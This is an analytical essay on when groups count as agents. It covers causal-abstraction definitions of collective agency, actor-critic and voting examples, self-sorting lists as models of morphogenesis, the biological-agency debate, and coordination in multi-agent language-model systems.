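One simple causal experiment is to replace a firm's chief executive and see whether its policy survives. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) bases a definition on experiments of this kind. Roughly, a group is one agent if a simpler model, with a single agent in place of the members, correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the situation. Like Dennett's intentional stance, this definition bases agency on successful prediction, but it also requires the predictions to hold under intervention.

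### Policies that respond to change

A causal model consists of variables and rules for how each variable depends on others. An intervention replaces one of the rules, and the model then predicts the effect on the other variables.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, show how interventions can reveal an agent. A mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will go left instead. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

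Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

A policy is the rule that connects what a system observes with what it does, so a system can react to events without changing its policy. A thermostat switches the heating on whenever the room is cold. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count a thermostat as an agent, although they do count a thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a cooling device. Levin and Resnik count the thermostat alone as an agent.

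Jørgensen and colleagues express the idea with a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome. Let $c$ stand for the rules governing everything else in the model, and $\pi(c)$ for the policy that a variable follows in that context. The variable is an agent if, in every context,

$$\pi(c) \in \arg\max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \pi', c\,]$$

In other words, the agent's policy always has the highest expected utility available, given what everything else is doing. This is called best response. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which Hammond co-wrote, allows other notions of rationality to take its place. The agent is non-trivial if its policy differs between at least two contexts.

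### When two models agree

To apply this to a group, Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed model, which includes the members, with a simple one, which may contain a single agent in their place. A translation $\tau$ converts outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and a second translation $\omega$ does the same for interventions. In slightly simplified notation, the simple model is a valid abstraction if

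$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V) \mid do(y)\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^* \mid do(\omega(y))\big)$$

Here $V$ and $V^*$ are the variables of the two models, and $do(y)$ means performing intervention $y$. The equation must hold for every intervention that $\omega$ translates, and when nobody intervenes. If the models have several equilibria, the full sets of possible results must match.

Suppose the price of steel rises. We could predict a firm's orders by working out how every manager and buyer will react and adding up the results. We could also treat the firm as a single profit-seeking agent and work out what it would order at the new price. The firm passes the test if both methods give the same answer for this change and for every other change the single-agent model covers.

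*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), which Weichwald co-wrote, introduced the requirement that models at different levels of detail agree under intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues extend this requirement to models that contain agents. They also define a strong version, in which every intervention in the simple model has at least one counterpart in the detailed model.

### The actor and the critic

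Actor-critic systems are a common type of AI system that learns from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored only on accuracy, so it scores as well for correctly predicting a low reward as for correctly predicting a high one. The actor picks the action the critic rates highest. The pair behaves as if it were maximizing reward, although neither part does so.

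Researchers use causal diagrams to infer an AI system's incentives, but an apparently reasonable diagram can give a puzzling result. Kenton and colleagues describe one, for an actor-critic system, which implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings. They suggest that a diagram with a single reward-seeking agent would also be accurate, but do not explain why. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent diagram is a strong abstraction of the two-part system.

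In their model, the actor chooses action 0 or 1, which leads to state 0 or 1. If action $a$ leads to state 1 with probability $s_a$, and the two states bring a reward with probabilities $r_0$ and $r_1$, the critic's prediction is

$$Q(a) = r_0(1-s_a) + r_1 s_a$$

Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and action 1 does so with probability 0.8. At first the reward probabilities are 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. Then an experimenter swaps the two reward probabilities.

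| Situation | Critic's prediction for action 0 | Critic's prediction for action 1 | Actor's choice | Choice in the one-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewards swapped | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards swapped, critic frozen | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1 | Not covered |

In the first two rows, a single agent that compared the true chances of reward would make the same choices. In the third row, the experimenter stops the critic from updating, and the actor keeps choosing what is now the worse action. This result does not contradict the one-agent model, because that model has no critic to freeze. So the actor and critic together are a reward-seeking agent only as long as nobody interferes with the link between them.

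The proof also assumes that the critic correctly predicts the rewards for actions the actor doesn't take. Best response alone does not guarantee this, since the critic's score depends only on its prediction for the action taken. With the original rewards, suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.41 for action 0 but wrongly predicts 0.1 for action 1. The actor then chooses action 0, the critic's prediction is accurate, and neither part can improve its own score by changing. The pair keeps getting a reward of 0.41 when it could get 0.76. In practice, the actor would have to try both actions often enough for the critic to correct its predictions.

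### Why a shared goal is not enough

Agents can get stuck in the same way when they all want the same thing. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ.

A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two best-responding agents may both settle on 0, because neither gains by switching alone. Watson's clerks kept their old filing system for the same reason. The pair is not a collective agent, because the one-agent model has only one possible result and the detailed model has two.

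If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the pair passes the test. Whether two agents with the same goal form a collective agent can therefore depend entirely on how they reason about each other. An earlier algorithm by Kenton and colleagues does not make this distinction. It merges a human and a robot into one agent when they share a utility function, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error.

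### Five countries vote on pollution

Few real groups will match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate version of the test. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Each citizen has the utility function

$$U = aq - bq^2 - dQ^2$$

where $q$ is the pollution of the citizen's own country and $Q$ is the world total. The values of $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary between citizens. The interventions reduced $a$, the benefit from pollution, for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

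In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form, and $A$, $B$ and $D$ in place of the citizens' values. Its best response is

$$q = \frac{A}{2B} - \frac{D}{B}\,Q$$

The team trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in each country's $A/B$. They then tested the predictions on 500 new interventions and compared them with a baseline that always predicted the pre-intervention pollution levels.

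| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | It maximizes its citizens' total utility, with payments that reward honest reporting | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median | It takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

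The first result mainly checks that the method works. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form as the country's, so the team knew in advance that an exact match existed. The median voting result is more informative because a match wasn't guaranteed. But the citizens' preferences all came from the same fairly narrow ranges, and the median citizen was probably much like the average one. A country divided into two opposed camps would be a harder test.

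The simple model fails in the third result because the dictator is drawn at random, so the result doesn't show that a country stops being an agent when one person decides. Each dictator's utility function has the form that the simple model assumes. If the same citizens were dictators throughout, the model would fit perfectly, and each dictator's preferences would serve as the country's own. With a random draw, the simple model still predicts one level of pollution per country for any intervention, but the actual level depends on which citizen is drawn. The baseline's error is also nearly four times as large under this rule as under the other two, which shows how much of the variation comes from the draw.

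The two successes are weaker evidence of agency than they look. Rearranging the best-response equation gives

$$\frac{A}{B} = 2\left(q + \frac{D}{B}\,Q\right)$$

Some set of values for $A/B$ will therefore exactly reproduce whatever the five countries do. The network could use information about all 1,000 citizens to find those values. Even a government that polluted more whenever its citizens wanted less would fit, as an agent with perverse preferences. The low errors show that the network could learn how pollution responds to the interventions, but a network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well.

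The simple model would be easier to refute if each country's $A/B$ could depend only on its own citizens. Changes in other countries would then not affect a country's $A/B$, and that country's pollution would have to fall linearly as the world total rose.

Researchers face a similar problem when they use causal abstraction to argue that a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as needed. They even found perfect matches between an algorithm for a language task and language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers had presumed causal requirements would prevent this kind of triviality. The proof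 is about neural networks and does not directly apply to groups. But Jørgensen and colleagues set almost no general limits on $\omega$ and leave further restrictions to be decided case by case, so the strength of a claim that a group is an agent depends on the restrictions chosen for that case.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups cannot be non-trivial agents. The result has three assumptions:

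- The simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- The parts that make up the supposed agent have fixed policies, which stay the same whatever changes elsewhere.
- The translation keeps all the detail in the information that the supposed agent responds to, so different inputs never become the same input in the simple model.

The proof compares any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, both have counterparts in the detailed model. The parts follow the same policies in both, and translating between the models loses no detail about their inputs, so the group's policy must also be the same in both. The group's policy therefore never changes, which means the group cannot be a non-trivial agent.

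To see why the third assumption matters, imagine guards who always admit people with red passes and always refuse people with blue ones. If the simple model records only that someone showed a pass, and the proportion of red passes rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the guards will seem to have switched from refusing most people to admitting most, even though their policy has not changed.

This test is much stricter than requiring a system to reach the same end despite disturbance, which both a bee swarm and a thermostat do. Kilobots follow a fixed program, so a thousand of them are not a non-trivial agent, even though they reliably form a starfish. The same may be true of a bee swarm. If small cavities became safer than large ones, scouts would presumably still dance longest for large cavities, because they inherit that preference. Natural selection might change the preference over many generations,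 but then the agent would be the bees together with their evolution, just as a thermostat is an agent only together with its designers.

If the parts do adjust their policies, the result doesn't apply, and the group may or may not be an agent.

### What still passes the test

Any behaviour is a best response to a constant utility function, which rates every outcome the same. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that describing a system this way predicts nothing. They require an agent's policy to vary, which excludes the rock in the pipe, but a policy that varies for any reason still qualifies under a constant utility. For example, a door hinge that stiffens in cold weather would count as a non-trivial agent that is indifferent to every outcome.

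One remedy is to ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose such a score. In a simple choice between left and right, a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A constant utility also scores 0, because it gives no reason to expect one choice over another. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, since its behaviour is just as predictable.)

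The test also does not depend on how a group works inside, so a group can pass with or without a central controller. If the nine robots copy a tenth that changes course whenever someone moves the charging station, a model with one agent would correctly predict where all ten go. They would then count as a collective agent, even though nine of them have no part in the decision. To discover the leader, an experimenter would have to mislead the robots one at a time, which the one-agent model cannot represent.

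### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

An actor-critic system counts as two agents if the model includes the critic and as one if it doesn't. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that all judgments about agency depend on choices like this. They describe a reference frame made up of four such choices: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables determine whether it is the source of its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting.

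A stick in someone's hand, for example, could be part of the person or part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have that as its goal. The fourth choice explains the disagreement about working thermostats, which adapt if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change of policy does.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason they give is that goals can always be specified more finely. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. An experimenter could separate these two goals by offering the player a choice between a slow, safe win and a quick, risky one, but finer distinctions would remain untested.

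Abel and colleagues are right that a judgment about agency needs a frame, but they go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. Their argument, which they describe as purely philosophical, shows that many systems are agents in one plausible frame and not in another. It does not show this for every system, and it is hard to think of a sensible frame in which the rock adapts to the width of the pipe. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a measurement of speed can still be wrong once the frame is fixed.

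Jørgensen and colleagues' work also provides a way to check whether two frames are consistent. The two descriptions of the actor-critic system give the same answers to every question that both can address, but only the one that includes the critic also predicts the effect of freezing it. Since this more detailed model can answer everything the one-agent model can, it is fair to ask whether calling the pair an agent explains anything more or is just a convenient shortcut.

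## Whether the parts alone can explain the goal

The same question arises for swarms and tissues, which many researchers explain through their parts alone, without a central controller. Written out in full, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The group reaches the same end from different starting points and despite disturbance.
2. Each part follows local rules.
3. No part, and no outside source acting at the time, holds the end and directs the other parts towards it.
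4. The rules and the interactions between the parts are enough to produce the outcome.
5. Therefore, no controller is needed to explain the outcome.

A group can have a controller even when its parts' rules and interactions are enough to explain what it does, because the controller may be one of the parts. A firm's director, for example, may follow simple rules about whatever reaches her desk. The staff and their interactions, including hers, are enough to produce the firm's results, yet she is still a controller. Researchers therefore need to check separately for a controller among the parts, and ruling one out is often difficult. In the tadpoles whose pigment cells invaded other tissues, every cell may have followed local rules, but a few instructor cells changed the behaviour of all the rest.

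A claim that a group reaches its goal "despite disturbance" needs to specify which disturbances. Crazy ants, for example, carry a load past many obstacles but can get stuck at a gap that only a single ant fits through. Showing that a set of rules is enough to produce a behavior is also easier in a model than in an animal. Simulated rock ants that judge nests by a fixed standard choose much as real ones do, but real ants may use some other rule. Nobody has a full list of the rules that a flatworm's cells follow. A computer program avoids this problem because anyone can read its rules.

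### Lists that sort themselves

A sorting algorithm is a procedure for putting a list in order. Normally one program inspects the list and moves the numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, instead made each number follow a rule of its own, as a simple model of cells that find their places along an embryo's body. They adapted three well-known algorithms:

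- *Bubble.* A number compares itself with the neighbours on either side. It swaps with the left one if that is larger, or with the right one if that is smaller.
- *Insertion.* A number waits until everything to its left is in order, then swaps with its left neighbour if that is larger.
- *Selection.* A number aims for a target position, at first the far left. If the number there is larger, the two swap, however far apart they are. If it is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

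Only the bubble rule is strictly local, because the insertion rule uses information about a whole stretch of the list and the selection rule can swap distant numbers. A main program starts the numbers and monitors the process, but does not determine their moves.

All three versions sorted lists of 100 numbers from random starting orders. A list of four shows why the bubble version has to succeed:

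| List | Pairs in the wrong order | "Sortedness" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 1 4 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 2 4 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 100% |

The middle column counts all pairs in the wrong order, whether or not the two numbers are neighbours. At the start, 2 and 4 both come before 1, and 4 comes before 3. Each swap corrects one pair and leaves the relative order of every other pair unchanged, so the count falls by one. The swaps stop only when no two neighbours are in the wrong order, which means the list is sorted. The rule is therefore enough to sort the list, although it uses no information about the order of the list as a whole.

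The same reasoning predicts how many swaps sorting takes. A hundred numbers form 4,950 pairs, and in a random list, on average, half of them are in the wrong order. Bubble and insertion sort both swap only neighbours that are in the wrong order, so each should take 2,475 swaps on average. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 2,449 for bubble sort, 2,483 for insertion sort and 2,476 for lists that mixed the two.

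### Damaged numbers and backward steps

Zhang and colleagues then damaged up to three numbers in each list. Some of these could not start a swap, but their neighbours could still move them. With one such number, the bubble version still sorted the list perfectly, because its rule lets either number in a pair make the swap.

Under the published rule, a list of this kind can get stuck only where two damaged numbers are next to each other, so three damaged numbers could leave at most two errors. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 2.64 errors. Either the runs stopped early or the program differed slightly from the written rule, so even here the published description may not include everything that affects the result.

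Other damaged numbers could not move at all, and under the bubble rule no other number can get past them. If the 3 is fixed in the list 5 6 3 1 2 4, the list is stuck immediately, with only the 3 in its proper place. Zhang and colleagues count an error wherever a number is smaller than the one before it, so this list has only two errors. Their average of 1.91 errors for 100 numbers with one fixed is similarly misleading, because if the fixed number is near the middle, about half of the others will end up on the wrong side of it.

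Selection sort does better because its numbers can swap across the wall. This difference is obvious from the rules, but someone who knew only that the list's goal was to be sorted would have no reason to expect it.

Zhang and colleagues put most weight on temporary drops in "sortedness", the percentage of numbers that are larger than the one before them, counting the first number as correct. When sortedness falls before rising further, they call it "delayed gratification" and compare it with going around an obstacle. They score it by subtracting the drop from the gain that follows and dividing the result by the drop. In the bubble version, the average score rose from 0.24 with no damaged numbers to 0.37 with three, and they conclude that the list backtracks more when it meets defects.

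The list of four above casts doubt on this interpretation. Its sortedness falls from 75 to 50 per cent and then rises to 100, which gives a score of 1, although nothing is damaged. Yet the number of pairs in the wrong order never rises, and the same is true of every bubble or insertion list, damaged or not. A fall in sortedness therefore does not show that a list is giving up progress to get past an obstacle. The increase with damage still needs explaining, but decentralization cannot fully explain it, because the ordinary, centrally run versions showed it too. Selection, which performs best with fixed numbers, showed no clear trend.

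### Clusters that nobody programmed

Zhang and colleagues also mixed the rules, assigning one to each number at random. The lists still sorted themselves. During sorting, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster, even though the rules include no way to detect a neighbour's rule.

In lists that mixed the bubble and selection sorting rules, the share of neighbours with matching rules started at 0.5 and peaked at 0.72. In control lists, where both labels stood for the same rule, chance fluctuations alone produced a peak of 0.65. For selection and insertion, the peaks were 0.69 in the mixed lists and 0.57 in the controls. The clustering is real, but weaker than a comparison with the starting share of 0.5 suggests.

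Differences in speed probably explain much of the clustering. Selection needs fewer than half as many swaps as the other two rules, so numbers following it can settle while the others are still moving. When Zhang and colleagues used lists with ten copies of each value, so that clusters could survive in a sorted list, the clusters lasted to the end in both mixes that included selection. They accept that speed may be the explanation, but also write that the numbers act as though they had an affinity for their own kind. A simple check would be to slow the selection numbers to match the others, which should remove most of the clustering if speed is the cause.

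The goal of sorting the list did not predict the clusters. Zhang and colleagues found them by watching the list as they might watch an unfamiliar animal. This supports their method, but not attributing a goal.

Knowing the goal can make the outcome easier to predict. Someone who knows only that every number moves towards ascending order can predict how an undamaged list will end, without knowing the rules or working through 2,475 swaps. This works for all three rules and for mixtures of them. It works less well when the numbers have conflicting goals. Zhang and colleagues set one rule to sort upwards and another downwards, in lists that started about 50 per cent sorted. The lists finished about 38, 43 or 74 per cent sorted, depending on the combination. Someone who knew only the goals might expect a stalemate, but would need the rules to predict where it would settle.

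### How a system works and where its goal came from

The list ends in ascending order because each swap corrects a pair, but also because a programmer wrote a rule that moves smaller numbers left. Reversing that rule would have produced a descending list by the same kind of process. The argument against a controller is only about how the system operates, not where its rules came from, so it does not show that nobody had the goal in mind when writing the rules.

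A programmer may write the parts' rules with the result already in mind. Under natural selection, rules spread without a plan, because animals whose rules worked leave more descendants. Training falls between the two, because nobody writes the final rules but the training program may contain the goal, as it did for the simulated tissue that formed a flag.

The origin of a rule can also help explain where it fails. Some insects lay eggs on glass panes or car bonnets, apparently because they mistake them for water. A healthy insect can make this mistake because its response evolved in places where surfaces that looked like these were usually water.

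### Is biological agency a useful concept?

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether goals explain anything that mechanisms and natural selection do not. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and Richard Gawne argue in *Biological agency* that goals explain nothing more. They criticize the view that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. On their account, mechanisms explain how an organism heals a wound, and natural selection explains why those mechanisms exist. Adding that the organism heals because it has the goal of healing does not help predict when healing will fail.

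They also object that nobody can test whether an organism as a whole causes something, since every useful experiment changes one of its parts or properties. They reject the idea that simple organisms must have a little agency because complex ones evolved from them, pointing out that birds evolved from ancestors that could not fly at all.

The science writer Philip Ball replies in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that this treats agency as a rival theory when it is a phenomenon to be explained. Ice melts because of what its molecules do, but melting is still real. He also objects to equating goals with adaptation. Natural selection gave foxes the tendency to chase hares, but that does not explain how a particular fox decides whether a chase is worth the effort. Similarly, natural selection cannot explain vision without optics and neuroscience.

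Sonia Sultan, a biologist at Wesleyan University whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticize, says they misunderstood it. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), she describes agency as a physical result of natural processes, with nothing "spooky" about it and no conscious desire involved. She and her colleagues define it as a living system's capacity to help maintain itself by regulating its structures and activities in response to conditions. She thinks the hypothesis that agency in this sense is widespread can be tested. DiFrisco answers that talking about an organism's decisions is just a short way of referring to the mechanism that determines its behaviour.

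Ball is right that natural selection does not explain how a goal operates, but DiFrisco and Gawne hold that mechanisms explain this, so his point alone does not show that biologists need the concept of agency. His comparison of agency with melting also sets a high standard, because physicists can measure the melting point of ice or iron in the same way and use it to make predictions. Agency has no comparable measure, and the philosopher Henry Potter tells Quanta Magazine that developing one would be the main way to make it a scientific concept.

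DiFrisco and Gawne's doubt that anyone can identify a goal without relying on natural selection or asking the organism is less convincing. An experimenter can work out a thermostat's setpoint by warming or cooling its sensor, without knowing who built it or why. The same method finds very little evidence of a goal in a self-sorting list. A false reading of a neighbour's value would make a number move the wrong way, but nothing in the list registers how far the whole list is from being sorted.

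The two sides may be closer than they sound. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that the voltage of a whole cell can control the channels in its membrane, and they count this as an ordinary mechanism. So they should not object in principle to a goal that is a measurable state of a group, as long as experimenters can change that state and observe the effect.

### Cognitive words for cells

Words such as "memory" and "decision" raise a further difficulty, because people first used them for minds. The philosopher Fred Adams argues that plants and bacteria are not cognitive because they respond to the here and now in a hardwired, inflexible way. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, he holds that cognition requires internal states that represent something, can be wrong, and can represent a thing in one way rather than another. For example, someone may want to meet the mayor but not the new neighbour, without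 realizing that they are the same woman.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, reply that plant behaviour is in many ways like animal behaviour, so calling plants cognitive is not a metaphor. Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that flatworms meet Adams's conditions in a basic form, because an electrical pattern in a worm can indicate not how many heads it has now but how many it should grow after an injury.

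Adams's requirement that a state can be wrong is fairly easy to meet, since even a thermostat meets it. The flatworm evidence is less clear than Chis-Ciure and Levin suggest, because most of the altered worms that looked normal did not grow a second head when cut again. The evidence also does not show that cells can represent one thing under two descriptions, as the person in the mayor example does. Adams therefore has good reason to resist using these words in their full psychological sense, though biologists can still use them in a weaker sense if they define it.

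Figdor (2023), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, distinguishes three ways of defining a cognitive ability. One takes human thought as the standard. Another, which she calls cybernetic, counts anything that processes information in the right way, whatever it is made of. The third defines an ability as biologists define other evolved traits, by tracing it through related species. For example, a bat's wing and a monkey's arm are both forelimbs, despite their different uses, because both descend from the forelimb of a common ancestor.

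Claims about cognition in bacteria or plants usually rely on the cybernetic definition, which ignores evolutionary descent. If "memory" means any lasting internal change that alters later responses, a cell, a person and a robot can all have it. That does not show that they inherited it from a common ancestor, as bats and monkeys inherited their forelimbs. Figdor calls each of the three approaches, including the cybernetic one, the basis of a valid research programme, but her distinction limits what researchers can infer about one system from another. A finding about rat memory may help to explain memory in mice because they inherited similar brains, but researchers need separate evidence before applying it to a robot or a flatworm's skin.

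### Judging a description by its results

Michael Levin's answer to such objections is practical. He argues in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* that words such as "goal" and "machine" propose ways of dealing with a system rather than state what it really is. A clock responds to rewiring, a thermostat to a new setting and a dog to training. Claims that cells respond to methods borrowed from psychology will "live or die by their consequences at the lab bench". Chis-Ciure and Levin add that such language should lead to more new research than conventional descriptions do.

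This is a reasonable standard, and it can count against goal language as well as for it. Levin and Resnik accept that the best explanation of some kinds of self-regulation may not mention agency, and that natural selection alone may best explain many adaptations. Discoveries by researchers who talk about goals are not enough to meet the standard, because the researchers might have made the same ones without such talk. Durant and colleagues, for instance, first assumed that the drug had not affected the flatworms that looked normal. The idea of a stored body plan may have helped them interpret the hidden change, but it did not obviously lead them to expect it.

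A false idea can also inspire a good experiment, so inspiring one is a stronger reason to use a description than to believe it. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen and raise her offspring. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, use this as an example of goal language that misled researchers, since the workers collectively control the queen.

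Bourrat and Barron nevertheless think goal language is useful when it is shorter than a step-by-step explanation or suggests new hypotheses. A full account of the heart would fill a book, but for many purposes it is enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood. They treat whether the heart has a goal as a separate question. To be a candidate for having one, a system must be able to keep itself going and reproduce when someone moves it around within its normal surroundings. Most single-celled organisms and many insect colonies meet this condition, but a heart does not, because it works only when correctly connected to the rest of the body.

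### Real goals, useful fictions and idle redescriptions

The dispute leaves three positions on whether a group has a goal:

| Position | What it claims | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is real at the group level | Some state of the group registers the goal and helps to steer the parts | Changing that state, while leaving the parts' rules alone, sends the group to a new end that researchers predicted |
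| The goal is a useful fiction | The group behaves as if it had a goal, within limits | The goal gives quick and mostly correct predictions, but they fail where the mechanism says they should |
| The goal is an idle redescription | Talk of a goal adds nothing to an account of the parts | Researchers can name the goal only after seeing the result, or a model of the parts predicts just as much with no more effort |

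A realist can accept that the parts explain the result. Bourrat and Barron distinguish a strong sense of having a goal, which they reject, from a weak one. A goal in the strong sense is one that nobody could explain through physics and chemistry, even in principle, while the weak sense is compatible with such an explanation. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* proposes a higher standard than the weak sense requires: a scientific account of agency should show both where agency fits among causes and that it is indispensable to explanation. A realist who accepted only the weak sense could meet the first requirement but fail the second.

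A thermostat has a real goal in this weak sense, because turning the dial changes the temperature at which the room settles without changing the wiring. The self-sorting list has no such setting, and the only way to get a different order is to change the rules the numbers follow. Treating the list as if it had a goal helps predict how an undamaged list will end up, but it helps little in explaining the clusters.

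Whether the flatworm has a real goal is still an open question. The goal would count as real if researchers could set the worm's electrical pattern and correctly predict the anatomy that grows after a cut. To check that the goal isn't just another way of describing the chemistry, a rival team should try to predict the same results from a model of the chemical signals alone.

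## Whether groups of AI agents are collective intelligences

A person writes the goal of a team of language-model agents into its instructions, where anyone can read it. The team's developers can also read the messages the agents send one another, which nobody can do with a flatworm's cells. It is harder to tell whether these messages help the team reach its goal, and how much of the team's direction comes from a single source.

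### How developers arrange the agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of group: independent agents, workers under an orchestrator, peers that exchange messages, and a hybrid in which workers under an orchestrator also message one another. As of late 2026, developers also use shared workspaces, where agents post to a common forum, edit the same files and choose their own tasks.

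| Arrangement | What directs the agents | Central controller while they work? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | Instructions that each receives at the start | No |
| Orchestrator and workers | An agent or program that holds the whole task and assigns the pieces | Yes |
| Peers exchanging messages | A copy of the task in each agent, and the others' messages | No, unless one peer takes over |
| Shared workspace | A copy of the task in each agent, and what others have left in the files and forum | No, unless someone decides who does what |
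| Hybrid | An orchestrator and the other workers' messages | Yes, though workers can also influence one another directly |

All five have designers, namely the company that trained the model and the person who wrote the instructions. If the agents work in rounds, a program also sets their timing, as a pacemaker does. The shared workspace is the most like a termite nest, because one agent's unfinished file can prompt another to continue it.

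Appointing a leader doesn't always change much. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a shared workspace and 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Some groups were only told to form teams, some received a list of roles, and in others the agents had to take assignments from a "CEO" agent. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

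The choice of model affected coordination much more. Agents running the oldest models proposed conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents running two newer models got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by staying out of one another's files, so a group may run smoothly with very little interaction. Only agents running Claude Sonnet 5 did well while also working on shared files.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

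In Riedl's guessing game, ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each pick a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. There is no orchestrator, and the agents don't exchange messages. They aren't given the number of other agents or the others' guesses. The only feedback after each round is that the total was "too high" or "too low".

The usual strategy for such games, guessing the middle of the remaining range, fails if everyone follows it. Suppose the target is 173. When all ten agents guess 17, the total is 170, and when they all guess 18, it is 180, so the group swings between too low and too high. The group could reach 173 if seven agents guessed 17 and three guessed 18, but nobody can tell each agent which number to guess.

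Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- *Plain.* The instructions explained the game and recommended guessing the middle of the range.
- *Persona.* Each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- *Theory of mind.* Each agent had a persona and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

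Riedl tested for synergy using Ψ, with the group's error as the feature to predict, and a pairwise measure called emergence capacity. When the groups were pooled, both measures showed significant synergy in every condition. The results for single groups were weaker. On Ψ, only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed a test that 5 per cent should pass by chance. On the pairwise measure, 37 per cent of plain groups, 44 per cent of persona groups and 18 per cent of theory-of-mind groups passed.

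Which condition shows synergy also depends on the baseline. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and removed steady trends, the plain and persona groups showed synergy on the pairwise measure, but the theory-of-mind groups did not. Against a baseline of simulated agents that searched by halving and ignored one another, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy. Riedl reasonably regards the second baseline as stricter, since it removes patterns caused by all the agents following the same feedback. Even so, the complete reversal is a reason for caution about any single result.

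The conditions differ more clearly on other measures. Agents with personas were more likely to settle into distinct roles, such as guessing consistently low, and the theory-of-mind instruction strengthened this. The combined guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only in the theory-of-mind groups. However, adding a third agent to the best pair improved the prediction very little, so the agents were mostly aligned with the same signal.

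The success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups did better when both were high (an interaction of 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl interprets the redundancy as alignment on a shared goal and the synergy as distinct, complementary roles, and concludes that a group needs both. This fits the game, because ten agents need to aim at the same total while guessing different numbers. But Riedl randomized the prompts, not the levels of synergy and redundancy, so something else could have caused both the high levels and the success. A test of whether the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

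Riedl also ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models. Their success rates were:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

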